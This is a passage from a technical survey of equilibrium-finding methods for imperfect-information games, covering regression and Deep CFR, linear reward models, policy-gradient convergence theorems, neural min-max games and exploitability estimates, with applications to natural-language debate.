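In practice, the method does much better than its bound. Waugh and colleagues used a regression tree, which repeatedly splits the data on one feature at a time, with eight features such as the chance of winning the hand and the size of the pot. They compared trees of different sizes with hand-made groupings after 100,000 iterations in Leduc hold'em. The best grouping was 16 times as exploitable as a slightly smaller tree, which was about two-thirds the size of the full strategy. For a tree a little under half the full size, the grouping closest in size was 3.5 times as exploitable. With trees, exploitability fell as quickly as with a full table and then leveled off, at a lower level for larger trees. Unlike with groupings, adding detail to a tree always seemed to help.

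These trees saved at most about 78% of the table, and the game is small enough to traverse in full on every iteration. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) uses neural networks as the regressors instead of trees.

### Other ways to turn regrets into policies

Regression CFR ignores actions with negative regret. Most reinforcement learning algorithms use the softmax function instead, which makes the probability of an action proportional to $e^{R/\tau}$, where $R$ is its total regret and $\tau$ is a temperature. With total regrets of 3 and 1, regret matching chooses the first action 75% of the time, while softmax with $\tau=1$ chooses it 88% of the time. Softmax also gives actions with negative regret some probability.

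*Alternative Function Approximation Parameterizations for Solving Games* (D'Orazio, Morrill and colleagues, 2020) extends the theory to a family of such rules, called link functions. One group makes probabilities proportional to $(R^+)^{p-1}$, where $R^+$ is the regret with negative values replaced by zero. The case $p=2$ is regret matching, for which the paper improves the earlier bound.

For softmax, let $\epsilon(I)$ be the total difference over all iterations between the policy that the estimated regrets produce at $I$ and the one that the true regrets would produce. If payoffs are at most $U$ in size, average regret is at most

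$$\sum_I\left[\frac{\tau\ln A+2U\epsilon(I)}{T}+\frac{2U^2}{\tau}\right].$$

Without estimation errors, setting $\tau$ proportional to $\sqrt T$ makes the bound go to zero as $T$ grows. Within each term, the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions, whereas the bound for regret matching grows with the square root. The difference matters when there are many possible statements, though even the logarithm can be large, since $\ln(10^{470})$ is about 1,080.

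The errors again add up over information sets. In Leduc hold'em with $U=1$, if the probabilities at each information set are off by a total of 0.01 in every iteration, the error terms contribute $468\times0.02\approx9.4$ to the bound, which is more than any player could lose.

D'Orazio and colleagues tested the rules with linear regression in Leduc hold'em and in two versions of goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes without seeing each other's bids. They made the features by randomly dividing the information sets into ten buckets and repeating this many times. More repetitions gave more features and smaller errors, and exploitability fell as the errors did. Softmax did better than all the rules based on positive regrets with 30 or 40 repetitions in Leduc hold'em, and with 60 or 90 in goofspiel with a shuffled prize deck. It had no advantage in goofspiel with a fixed order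 of prizes. Regret matching did better when there were enough features to make errors small.

The experiments isolate the effect of the link function, but they give little evidence of how much a linear model could compress a large game. In Leduc hold'em, 40 repetitions give 400 features per action, while a table for one player needs at most 468 entries per action. The random buckets also contain no information about which hands are alike. D'Orazio and colleagues stored the average policies in an exact table to avoid adding a second source of error to the comparison.

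### A linear model of the rewards

Regression CFR needs to know what every action would have earned at every information set, which outcome feedback does not reveal. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Efficient Learning of Imperfect Information Extensive-Form Games*, took what they call the first step toward linear function approximation in these games. They assume that the rewards are linear:

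$$r(s,a,b)=\phi(s,a,b)^{\top}\theta,$$

where $s$ is the hidden state, $a$ and $b$ are the two players' actions, and the unknown vector $\theta$ has length $d$.

This assumption is much weaker than the one behind linear Markov games because only the rewards have to be linear. The toy debate with additive argument strengths satisfies it with 81 features, one for each of the 80 arguments and one for the constant 1/2. A linear model of the debate's transitions needed at least ten million features.

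The difficulty is that a player can't compute $\phi(s,a,b)$ without knowing the state. Zhao and colleagues therefore construct composite feature vectors for pairs of an information set and an action. A natural way to do this for the max-player is to add up the features of all states in the information set $x$, each weighted by the probability that chance and the min-player's policy $\nu$ produce it:

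$$\phi^{\nu}(x,a)=\sum_{s\in x}\sum_b\pi^{\nu}(s)\,\nu(b\mid s)\,\phi(s,a,b).$$

Here $\pi^\nu(s)$ is the probability that chance and the min-player lead to $s$. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the product of the max-player's own probabilities on the way to $x$ and then $a$. Its expected reward at this step is then

$$\sum_{x,a}\mu(x,a)\,\phi^{\nu}(x,a)^{\top}\theta,$$

which is linear in both $\mu$ and $\theta$.

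In the earlier guessing game, player 2 earns 2 for correctly guessing heads and 1 for correctly guessing tails, so $\theta=(2,1)$. The feature vector is $(1,0)$ for a correct guess of heads, $(0,1)$ for a correct guess of tails and $(0,0)$ for a wrong guess. If player 1 picks heads with probability $p$, the composite features are $(p,0)$ for guessing heads and $(0,1-p)$ for guessing tails. Their dot products with $\theta$ are $2p$ and $1-p$, the correct counterfactual values.

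When the value of guessing heads goes from 1 to 0 to 1.6, as it did under regret matching, its composite feature vector goes from $(0.5,0)$ to $(0,0)$ to $(0.8,0)$, while $\theta$ stays the same.

The drawback is that learning requires knowing how the composite features change. Computing them this way requires the chance probabilities and the opponent's policy. A program that trains both players has access to both policies, but a player facing an outside opponent usually doesn't. The sum also runs over every hidden history in the information set, so private notes between debaters' turns would make it as unmanageable as ReBeL's belief vector.

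### Estimating the rewards from one outcome

Zhao and colleagues combine composite features with what they call a fictitious least-squares loss estimator. The standard least-squares estimator for linear bandits shows how one outcome can provide an estimate for every information set. Let $w(x)$ be the probability that chance and the opponent lead to $x$, and let $\psi(x,a)=\phi^\nu(x,a)/w(x)$ be the average features given that play has reached $x$. The matrix $S$ is the average of $\psi\psi^\top$ under the players' current policies. After taking action $a$ at $x$ and receiving reward $r$, the learner estimates

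$$\hat\theta=S^{-1}\psi(x,a)\,r.$$

The expected reward at $x$ and $a$ is $\psi(x,a)^\top\theta$, so the average of $\hat\theta$ is $S^{-1}S\theta=\theta$. The learner can then multiply $\hat\theta$ by the composite features of any other information set, including one it has never visited.

Suppose both players in the guessing game randomize evenly. Then $S$ has $1/8$ in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere. A correct guess of heads gives the estimate $(8,0)$, a correct guess of tails gives $(0,4)$, and a wrong guess gives $(0,0)$. Each correct guess happens a quarter of the time, so the average is $(2,1)$, even though no single estimate is close to it.

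If every pair of an information set and an action has its own feature, the estimated reward is $r/\mu(x,a)$ for the visited pair and 0 for all others. Tabular methods use the same estimate, apart from a small correction in the denominator.

### The regularized update and the balanced transition

The algorithm, F²TRL, puts the estimates into a follow-the-regularized-leader update. Such an update picks the policy with the highest estimated total reward, minus a penalty for being too far from random:

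$$\mu^{t+1}=\arg\max_{\mu}\Big\{\eta\sum_{k\le t}\sum_{x,a}\mu(x,a)\,\phi^{\nu^k}(x,a)^{\top}\hat\theta^k-\Psi(\mu)\Big\}.$$

The inner sum covers all steps of the game. The step size $\eta$ determines how strongly the estimates affect the policy. In the guessing game, with the usual entropy penalty and $\eta=0.1$, a first correct guess of heads has an estimated value of $0.5\times8=4$, which raises the probability of guessing heads from 0.5 to $e^{0.4}/(e^{0.4}+1)\approx0.60$.

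In a tree, the penalty also has to account for how different branches lead to different numbers of information sets. A balanced transition is an artificial rule for how play moves from one information set and action to the next information set. A simple version, suitable for tables, chooses among the possible next information sets in proportion to how many information sets lie below each. Let $p^*(x)$ be the product of these artificial probabilities on the way to $x$. Then the numbers $p^*(x)\mu(x,a)$ add up to 1 at each step, and their negative entropy can serve as the penalty:

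$$\Psi(\mu)=\sum_{x,a}p^*(x)\mu(x,a)\log\big(p^*(x)\mu(x,a)\big).$$

Zhao and colleagues propose a new balanced transition, which is central to their analysis. They prove that the regret is at most of order

$$\lambda\sqrt{dH^2T}$$

up to logarithms, once $T$ is large enough. They call $\lambda$ the balance coefficient.

A short calculation shows how such a coefficient can arise from the simple penalty above. Suppose rewards are between $-1$ and 1. When the steps are small, regret is at most about $H\log(XA)/\eta$ plus $\eta$ times a variance, added up over steps and episodes. At each step, the variance is

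$$\sum_{x,a}\frac{\mu(x,a)}{p^*(x)}\,\mathbb E\Big[\big(\phi^{\nu}(x,a)^{\top}\hat\theta\big)^2\Big]\ \le\ \sum_{x,a}\mu(x,a)\,\frac{w(x)^2}{p^*(x)}\,\psi^{\top}S^{-1}\psi\ \le\ \rho\,d,$$

where $\rho$ is the largest value of $w(x)/p^*(x)$. The last inequality holds because $\sum\mu(x,a)w(x)\,\psi^\top S^{-1}\psi$ is the trace of $S^{-1}S$, which is $d$. With the best $\eta$, the regret is of order $\sqrt{\rho\,dH^2T}$, again up to logarithms. This has the same form as the theorem, with $\sqrt\rho$ in place of $\lambda$. The calculation relies on small steps because a single estimate can be huge when the current policies rarely test some combination of features. This is one reason that bounds of this kind often require a large $T$.

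In the tabular case, $\rho$ doesn't appear, and the variance at each step is at most the sum of $w(x)/p^*(x)$ over information sets and actions. With the simple balanced transition and $A$ actions everywhere, this sum is $A$ times the number of information sets at that step, whatever the opponent does. Shared features mix the terms, so the proof has to use the largest ratio.

### How large the coefficient can be

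The theorem's bound is independent of the number of information sets only if $\lambda$ is too, and the paper's abstract gives no upper limit for $\lambda$. In the simplified calculation, $\rho$ can be very large. Suppose one player's plan is fixed and the opponent can steer play to any of $N$ information sets. The artificial probabilities of these sets add up to at most 1, so at least one set has $p^*(x)\le1/N$. If the opponent always steers play to that set, $\rho$ is at least $N$.

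In the toy debate, the first debater's opponent has made three choices among ten arguments before the first debater's last turn, so $\rho=1{,}000$. The second debater has heard four arguments before its last turn, so $\rho=10{,}000$. With $d=81$, $H=8$ and an exploitability of 0.1, the formula gives about $9\times10^9$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Balanced FTRL, the tabular method of Fiegel and colleagues, needs about $9\times10^{10}$ for the same game and exploitability, again ignoring constants and logarithms. For a debate in language with 100 tokens per turn, $\rho$ is $10^{1880}$.

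Such a factor can overstate the difficulty of the game. In the toy debate, random play needed only 580,000 episodes. The large $\rho$ comes from requiring the update to work against an opponent who may lead play to any transcript at any time. A different penalty, or an analysis that uses more of what the features share, might give a smaller factor. The balanced transition of Zhao and colleagues is one attempt at this, so $\rho$ is not a lower limit for their $\lambda$.

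They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of

$$\sqrt{d\min(d,H)\,T}.$$

An expression like this can arise from a simple game. Let $m=\min(d,H)$, and suppose each of $m$ steps has its own slot machine, with $d/m$ arms and one feature per arm. Learning each machine incurs regret of order $\sqrt{(d/m)T}$, so the total regret is of order $\sqrt{dmT}$. When $d\ge H$, the upper bound is larger than this lower bound by a factor of $\lambda\sqrt H$. The corresponding gap in the number of episodes is a factor of $\lambda^2H$, or $8\lambda^2$ in a game with eight steps. If each step can have its own vector $\theta$, the game can use $H$ machines with $d$ arms each, which raises the lower bound to $\sqrt{dH^2T}$ and reduces the gap in regret to a factor of $\lambda$.

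### Approximate rewards and computing time

An advantage of a linear reward model over approximate regrets is that its error bound doesn't depend on the number of information sets. Suppose the true rewards differ from linear ones by at most $e$ at each of the $H$ steps. The payoff of any pair of policies then differs by at most $He$ between the true game and the linear one, so an equilibrium of the linear game has exploitability of at most $2He$ in the true game. With $H=8$ and $e=0.005$, this bound is 0.08, even in a game with $10^{3759}$ information sets. For a debate whose only reward is the verdict at the end, the bound is $2e=0.01$. Learning from outcomes can add error, because a regression on rewards that aren't quite linear may not find the best linear approximation.

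Linear rewards do not shorten the computation. The regularized update defines a probability for every action at every information set. With an entropy penalty, the probabilities at one information set depend on the estimated rewards at every information set that can follow, so a direct implementation has to go through the tree. The composite features also change with the opponent's policy, so the learner can't just keep a running total of $\hat\theta$. A debater with $10^{470}$ possible statements per turn couldn't complete one such update, even if it needed only a few thousand debates to learn from.

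Zhao and colleagues write that experiments in various environments support the algorithm's effectiveness. Other recent papers address related problems. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Imperfect Information Extensive-form Games with Last-iterate Convergence under Bandit Feedback*, study whether the players' current policies converge, rather than their average policies. Fu, Liu and colleagues, in *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding*, return to the problem of fitting games such as no-limit Texas hold'em into limited memory. They represent information sets by embeddings, which are vectors learned in advance.

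## Neural networks in imperfect-information games

A neural network can learn its own features, so nobody has to design groupings or linear features by hand. But the network might be unable to represent a good strategy, or training might not find one that it can represent. In a large game, it is also hard to check whether training succeeded.

### Equilibria within a class of networks

Suppose a hider puts a ball in one of three boxes and a seeker opens one box, winning 1 if the ball is there. In equilibrium, both players choose each box a third of the time, and the seeker wins a third of the games. Now restrict the seeker to a network with a single parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The network flips two coins, each of which lands heads with probability $\theta$, and opens box 0, 1 or 2 according to the number of heads. It opens the three boxes with probabilities

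$$(1-\theta)^2,\qquad 2\theta(1-\theta),\qquad \theta^2 .$$

No $\theta$ makes these equal. The seeker can guarantee at most $1/4$, by choosing $\theta=1/2$. But against any hider strategy, the seeker can choose a $\theta$ that wins at least $1/3$ of the time. Whoever commits first does worse, so no pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

The seeker can fix this by keeping two networks, with $\theta\approx0.21$ and $\theta\approx0.79$, and flipping a coin before each game to choose between them. The seeker then opens each box exactly a third of the time.

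The minimax theorem requires that the average of any two available strategies also be available, which isn't true of the one-parameter class. In *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020) point out that in many games the payoff is linear in the strategies that networks represent, even though it is a complicated function of the networks' parameters. They prove that the game has a value if the classes of networks are compact and each player may mix networks from its class.

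*DUEL* (2026), which trains a "challenger" and a "solver" against each other on images, uses a similar result. An equilibrium in mixtures exists if the parameters lie in a compact set and the payoff is continuous. The next step in the proof is that $\max\min$ equals $\min\max$ for single parameter vectors, which doesn't follow. The three-box game meets both conditions, but its $\max\min$ is $1/4$ and its $\min\max$ is $1/3$.

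An equilibrium among mixtures of networks need not be an equilibrium of the full game. Suppose $\theta$ can't exceed $1/2$. The hider can always hide in box 2, because no allowed seeker opens it more than a quarter of the time. The seeker can guarantee a winning probability of $1/4$ with $\theta=1/2$, so neither player can gain within the class. But a seeker outside the class could always open box 2 and win every game, so exploitability in the full game is $1-1/4=0.75$.

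### One network in place of a mixture

Two networks were enough for three boxes. In general, Gidel and colleagues prove that a player can get within $\varepsilon$ of the restricted value by mixing at most

$$\frac{4D^2p}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{6RL}{\varepsilon^2}$$

networks. Here $p$ is the number of parameters of the opponent's network, $D$ is the most a player can change the payoff by switching networks, $R$ bounds the size of the parameters and $L$ bounds how quickly the payoff changes with them. One can get a bound of this form by drawing networks at random from the exact equilibrium mixture. The sample must perform about as well as the full mixture against a fine grid of opponents, and the logarithm of the number of grid points is proportional to $p$. With $D=1$, $p=100{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is $4\times10^7$ networks times the logarithm, although Gidel and colleagues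 expect far fewer to be enough in practice.

A single larger network can imitate a mixture of smaller networks if it receives a random number between 0 and 1 as input. It divides the interval into equal parts, one for each smaller network, and the part containing the random number determines which smaller network produces the output. In a game with several moves, the network has to keep the same random number until the end, or it will switch strategies partway through. AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II, received this kind of input as an opening plan drawn at random from human games.

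The main theorem follows from this construction and applies when payoffs are linear in each player's strategy. It states that there are two networks with $p$ parameters each that no opponent with about $\varepsilon\sqrt p$ parameters can beat by more than $\varepsilon$, up to constants, logarithms and a small extra term. To lose by no more than 0.1 to any network with 1,000 parameters, a player would need a network with about $10^8$ parameters.

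The theorem guarantees that such networks exist, but not that training finds them. Gidel and colleagues also trained a single pair of small networks by gradient steps on a version of Colonel Blotto, in which players divide an army among three battlefields. Averaged over 40 runs, the loss to an approximate best response fell during training.

### How approximation error enters Deep CFR

Deep CFR, the algorithm in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, follows the same steps as regression CFR but samples the game instead of going through all of it. In each iteration, it makes $K$ partial passes for one player, trying every action at that player's information sets and a single sampled action for the opponent and for chance. It then trains a network from scratch on the stored data from all iterations to predict each action's average advantage over the current policy. At the end, it trains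 a separate network to imitate the average policy.

Let $X$ be the player's number of information sets, $A$ the largest number of actions and $\Delta$ the range of payoffs. Let $\epsilon$ be the amount by which the network's mean squared error exceeds the lowest error that any function could achieve on the stored data. According to the paper, as the number of iterations grows, average regret is at most

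$$4X\sqrt{A\,\Delta\,\epsilon}$$

with high probability. This can't be quite right, because the units don't match. If payoffs are in dollars, $\epsilon$ is in squared dollars, and the bound comes out in dollars to the power $3/2$. One step of the proof treats a squared error as if it were the error itself. With the square restored, the same argument gives $4X\sqrt{A\Delta\sqrt\epsilon}$, which is larger when $\epsilon<1$ and has the same form as the bound for regression CFR.

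Leduc hold'em has 468 information sets per player and three actions. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and the typical prediction error is 0.001, then $\epsilon=10^{-6}$. The printed bound is 4.6 and the corrected one is 145, both above the maximum possible regret of 2. Both bounds are also meaningless for the main experiments, which used a poker game with over a billion information sets and a network with 98,948 parameters. Deep CFR nevertheless outperformed neural fictitious self-play, the leading neural method at the time.

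The theorem also assumes that the memory never fills up. The proof ensures this by allowing room for $KX$ samples per iteration, which is more than a table would need.

Errors can build up because each network affects the data for the next one. Suppose one action always earns 0.01 more than the other, but the network's estimate of the better action's average regret is always 0.02 too low. Regret matching then never plays that action, and average regret stays at 0.01 however long training lasts. The mistake also changes the measured values of earlier decisions, and so the targets for later networks. *An Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Solving Imperfect Information Extensive-Form Games* (Meng, Ge and colleagues, 2023) attributes the poor performance of neural versions of CFR to this accumulation. Its method chooses each new strategy without using the player's past strategies,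 and it significantly outperformed existing neural methods that learn from sampled play alone.

The network for the average policy adds its own error. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) avoids this by keeping the advantage networks from all iterations and drawing one at random for each game. This version had lower exploitability than Deep CFR and beat it in one-on-one poker. It needs more storage, since every iteration adds another network.

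### Policy gradients and iterate convergence

Policy-gradient methods directly change a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the payoff. They learn from complete games and use the current policy, so they need neither a stored mixture nor a second network. On their own, they tend to cycle in games with hidden information, and the theorems below all apply to methods with an added penalty that pulls the policies toward randomness or toward a reference policy.

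Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, gave the first such theorem for these games. They start from a problem with counterfactual values, which leave out the player's own probability of reaching an information set. To estimate these values from sampled games, a learner has to divide by that probability, as the tabular methods do. This produces huge estimates at rarely visited information sets, which make networks hard to train. Deep CFR avoids the division by trying all of one player's actions, but in Stratego this would mean visiting more than $10^{200}$ information sets per iteration, compared with at most 4,000 in a single game.

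Liu and colleagues instead leave the player's own probability in, so they need to divide the payoff of a sampled game only by the probability of the latest action. They weight the penalty for straying from randomness in the same way. They use smaller step sizes for earlier decisions, so that play near the start of the game stays stable while the players update their payoff estimates further down the tree.

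Let $D_t$ measure the distance between the policies at iteration $t$ and the equilibrium of the penalized game. With step sizes of order $1/\sqrt T$, the sum of $D_1,\dots,D_T$ is at most of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms and constants that depend on the game. At least one iteration therefore has $D_t$ at most of order $1/\sqrt T$, up to the same factors. If the penalty has strength $\tau$, the equilibrium of the penalized game has exploitability of order $\tau$ in the original game.

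This is best-iterate convergence, which guarantees that some iteration is good but doesn't identify which one. Liu and colleagues suggest computing exploitability regularly during training, but this is possible only in small games.

Kalogiannis and Farina, in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, proved last-iterate convergence in expectation. In their algorithms the two players take turns updating, and one learns faster than the other. The proof relies on hidden convexity. Suppose a loss has the form $f(x)=H(c(x))$, where $H$ is $\mu$-strongly convex and $c$ is invertible. Strong convexity gives $H-H^\star\le\|\nabla H\|^2/(2\mu)$. If the inverse of $c$ stretches distances by at most a factor $\Lambda$, the chain rule gives $\|\nabla H\|\le\Lambda\|\nabla f\|$. Together,

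$$f(x)-f^\star\ \le\ \frac{\Lambda^2}{2\mu}\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 ,$$

so a point where the gradient vanishes must be a global minimum, even though $f$ itself may not be convex.

In a game, $x$ is a player's policy, and $c(x)$ lists the product of the policy's probabilities along each path. The payoff is linear in these products, and the penalty provides the strong convexity. Recovering a policy from the products requires dividing by the probability of reaching each information set, so $\Lambda$ is large if the player rarely reaches some of them. To limit $\Lambda$, Kalogiannis and Farina have each player occasionally pick one of its own information sets at random and take the actions that lead there. If the first debater in the toy debate did this in 10% of games, its own choices would lead to any given information set with probability at least about $10^{-7}$.

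The numbers of iterations and sampled games are polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, the numbers of actions, the inverse exploration probabilities and $2^D$, where $D$ is the height of the game tree. The constant in the gradient inequality also depends on the numbers of information sets. Kalogiannis and Farina count these bounds as polynomial in the size of the game because the height is logarithmic in the size of the tree, but the tree of a language game is astronomically large.

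### Moving the reference policy

A fixed penalty leads to the equilibrium of a slightly different game. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removes this bias by penalizing distance from a reference policy and, each time the players solve the penalized game, making the solution the next reference. If the solution equals the reference, the penalty has no effect there, and that pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

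In the earlier guessing game, both players should choose heads a third of the time. If the first reference has them choose heads half the time and the penalty has strength 0.2, the first penalized equilibrium has $p\approx0.303$ and $q\approx0.389$. Exploitability falls from 0.5 to 0.086 after one round, 0.025 after two and 0.011 after three.

Yu and colleagues prove that the strategies get strictly closer to equilibrium every round and converge to one, but give no rate of convergence. The theorem applies to probability distributions over complete plans, of which there are exponentially many. It also assumes that there is an equilibrium in which every plan has positive probability.

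NashPG, the practical algorithm, is an approximation that uses a network, penalizes differences between action probabilities at the information sets it visits, and updates the reference after a fixed number of gradient steps. Yu and colleagues say it has no convergence guarantee. Its code differs by about 20 lines from that for running PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, separately for each player.

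| Source | What converges | Policies in the theorem | Does the theorem cover a shared network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | the best iterate, to a penalized equilibrium | a separate entry for every information set | no |
| Kalogiannis and Farina | the last iterate, to an approximate Nash equilibrium | separate parameters for every information set, direct or through a softmax | no |
| Yu and colleagues | the sequence of references, to a Nash equilibrium | a probability for every complete plan | no |

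Sharing parameters can invalidate the argument from hidden convexity. Suppose the hider in the three-box game uses boxes 0 and 2 equally often and never uses box 1. The one-parameter seeker wins with probability $\tfrac12\theta^2+\tfrac12(1-\theta)^2$, which has zero slope at $\theta=1/2$. A gradient method that starts at $\theta=1/2$ stays there and wins a quarter of the time, although $\theta=0$ or $\theta=1$ would win half the time. If the seeker had a separate probability for each box, the first gradient step would shift weight away from box 1.

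### What is proved for networks

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove convergence for games between actual networks, which they believe is the first such result for two-layer networks. Their introduction names AI safety debates among the applications of games between networks. Each player has a network with one hidden layer and a data set of $n$ inputs, and the loss is

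$$I_1(F)+I_2(F,G)-I_3(G),$$

where $F$ and $G$ are the networks' outputs on their data. The terms $I_1$ and $I_3$ are strongly convex, with modulus $\mu$, and $I_2$ is linear in each player's outputs. Both players start from suitably scaled random weights and take turns making gradient steps. If each hidden layer has width at least of order

$$\mu^2\,\frac{n^3}{d_{\mathrm{in}}},$$

up to logarithms, where $d_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the length of an input, the networks converge exponentially fast to a saddle point with high probability.

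The proof uses the inequality from hidden convexity, but a network's map from parameters to outputs isn't invertible, so the proof relies instead on the smallest singular value of the map's matrix of derivatives. If this value is positive, small changes in the parameters can move the outputs on all $n$ inputs in any direction, independently of each other. Earlier work on hidden convexity assumed that the value stays positive throughout training. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove it by showing that a wide enough network starts with a well-behaved matrix and reaches the saddle point before its weights have moved far. The proof requires cubic width because it allows a general game loss, while comparable results for ordinary loss minimization require only about $n$ hidden units.

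A network needs at least $n$ parameters to move $n$ outputs independently, and more if each output is a vector. If the inputs are all of a player's information sets, the network can't be smaller than the table. Suppose 50 numbers describe each of the 468 information sets in Leduc hold'em. With $\mu=1$ and ignoring constants, the required width is $468^3/50$, or about two million units. Such a network has around 100 million parameters, compared with 1,404 entries in the table. One could apply the theorem to a sample of information sets instead, but it would then guarantee nothing about the others.

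It doesn't directly apply to poker. It requires the coupling term to be linear in each player's outputs, but the payoff in a game tree contains products of the same player's action probabilities at successive moves. The output layer is also linear, with no softmax to turn scores into probabilities. Finally, it assumes that a saddle point exists, which can fail for a restricted class, as the three-box game shows.

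So these results don't explain how a network with 98,948 parameters can play well in a game with a billion information sets. The exponential eluder dimension of networks concerns a different problem, finding informative data, and that problem remains even if optimization always succeeds.

### Exact and estimated exploitability

Computing exploitability exactly requires finding a best response at every information set. Yu and colleagues did this for four games, the largest of which, a version of Hex with hidden moves, has about 27 million information sets. The same computation would also be feasible for the toy debate, which has 11 million. Yu and colleagues gave NashPG and four other methods the same network architecture and matched training budgets, with five runs each. NashPG's exploitability was comparable to that of the other methods in Kuhn poker, which has only 12 information sets,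 and as low or lower in the other three games.

Their three larger games, Liar's Dice, Battleship and two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, have at least $10^{20}$ information sets each. They trained a PPO opponent against each finished policy in these games for 10,000 updates and measured how much the opponent won. Since a true best response wins at least as much as any other opponent, this gives a lower bound on exploitability.

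The bound can be far below the policy's true exploitability. Suppose a policy plays perfectly unless its opponent makes one particular sequence of eight moves, with ten options for each, and then resigns. An opponent could win every game by playing that sequence, but a learner that picks moves at random would play it on average only once in $10^8$ games. A low estimate therefore doesn't show that a policy is hard to exploit, because its weakness may only be hard to find.

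*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) used a more thorough search. Its method learns a model of the game from both players' observations, then trains the policies mostly on games simulated by the model. This training can use different policy-gradient methods, including R-NaD and magnetic mirror descent (MMD). R-NaD, which was used in an earlier expert-level Stratego program, also moves its reference policy, while MMD keeps its reference fixed. The method is guaranteed to converge to equilibrium only if the model captures the game's structure exactly and stays fixed, and R-NaD's updates are exact.

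For two larger games, they trained ten PPO opponents for each side, evaluated each opponent over 100,000 games and kept the best result. The table gives the estimates at the end of training, averaged over ten training runs, with an interval of two standard deviations:

| Method | Goofspiel with 13 cards | Battleship on a 5×5 board |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.732 ± 0.075 | 1.022 ± 0.150 |
| MMD with a learned model | 0.763 ± 0.075 | 0.817 ± 0.161 |
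| R-NaD | 0.356 ± 0.291 | 1.155 ± 0.183 |
| R-NaD with a learned model | 0.168 ± 0.139 | 1.169 ± 0.256 |

These numbers are lower bounds for one search budget, so they can't be compared with exact values or with the estimates of Yu and colleagues. The learned model helped R-NaD in Goofspiel and MMD in Battleship but made little difference in the other two cases.

In phantom tic-tac-toe, where exploitability can be computed exactly, R-NaD with a learned model needed about a quarter as many real games to match the final result of R-NaD alone. In Leduc hold'em, the default settings made results worse. The model had not learned the initial deal properly, and even a tuned version sometimes dealt both players the same card.

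### Head-to-head results

Direct matches take less computation than searching for a best response, but they measure how a player does against particular opponents, not how exploitable it is. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always chooses rock beats one that always chooses scissors, while an equilibrium player only breaks even against both. In Goofspiel, Holeček and Lisý found no difference in match results between the learned-model version and the original methods, even though the exploitability estimates for R-NaD differed by a factor of two. They consider these estimates more reliable than match results.

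Yu and colleagues played NashPG against each of the other methods for 1,024 games per training run. In Texas hold'em, it won an average of 0.111 per game against MMD, with a standard deviation of 0.023 across runs. In Liar's Dice and Battleship, its advantage over MMD was less than one standard deviation. In all three, NashPG won between 0.092 and 0.174 per game against R-NaD and two methods that train repeated best responses. Replacing R-NaD's update rule with PPO removed most of its disadvantage in the larger games. This suggests that the choice of optimizer, which the convergence theorems barely cover, can matter as much as how a method moves its reference policy.

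Nobody can compute exact exploitability for Stratego, and the main evidence is the 15–1 match result of Sokota and colleagues' program against the top human player. That program also improves its policy during play by simulating a single policy-gradient step before each move. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) extends this to many steps. In Battleship, a player with the extra training won over 80% of games against an opponent without it.

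Such training can also make a policy more exploitable, because it may rely on a guess about what the opponent did earlier. Kubicek and colleagues describe a safeguard that lets the simulated opponent revise its earlier choices. With this safeguard, the new policy is no more exploitable than the old one if the values and the solution are exact, but their program uses a network's estimates of the values.

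They also bound how exploitable the policy can become without the safeguard, when training covers the whole game and a penalty of strength $\eta$ keeps the policy near the original. If the original has exploitability $\varepsilon$ and payoffs are at most 1 in absolute value, the new exploitability is at most $\varepsilon+\sqrt{4\varepsilon/\eta}$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\eta=0.2$, this is 0.46, so the bound doesn't rule out a nearly unexploitable policy becoming a poor one.

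## Games whose moves are sentences

In the simplest natural-language debate, each debater submits a single statement, here 100 tokens long, and a judge picks the winner. If each complete statement counts as one move, the debate is a matrix game with $N\approx10^{470}$ rows and as many columns. The number of rounds needed to approach equilibrium can still be modest, because under some conditions it depends only on $\ln N$, which is about 1,082.

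### What the learner sees after each round

Suppose that after every round a learner can find out what each of its $N$ moves would have earned. The Hedge algorithm, also known as multiplicative weights, is the softmax rule applied to total payoffs: it picks move $i$ with probability proportional to its weight $e^{\eta G_i}$, where $G_i$ is the move's total payoff so far. The sum $W$ of all weights starts at $N$. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, $\ln W$ rises in each round by at most $\eta$ times the learner's expected payoff, plus $\eta^2/8$. At the end, $W$ is at least as large as the weight of the best move. So if the best move earned $G_{\max}$ and the learner earned $G$ on average,

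$$\eta\,G_{\max}\le\ln N+\eta\,G+\frac{\eta^2T}{8},\qquad\text{hence}\qquad G_{\max}-G\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The best choice of $\eta$ makes the right side equal to $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$. If both debaters use Hedge, their average policies reach an exploitability of 0.1 after about 216,000 rounds.

Under outcome feedback, a learner whose moves have nothing in common instead faces the slot machine from the tabular lower bound, with $N$ arms and a single step. Its regret grows like $\sqrt{NT}$, so it needs on the order of $N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

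The Hedge calculation shows where the factor $N$ comes from. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, analyze a version that reads the payoff of one randomly chosen move per round and multiplies it by $N$. These estimates are right on average, but their mean square can be as large as $N$. The second term of the bound then becomes $\eta NT$, and the best $\eta$ gives a bound of $\sqrt{NT}$ up to logarithms.

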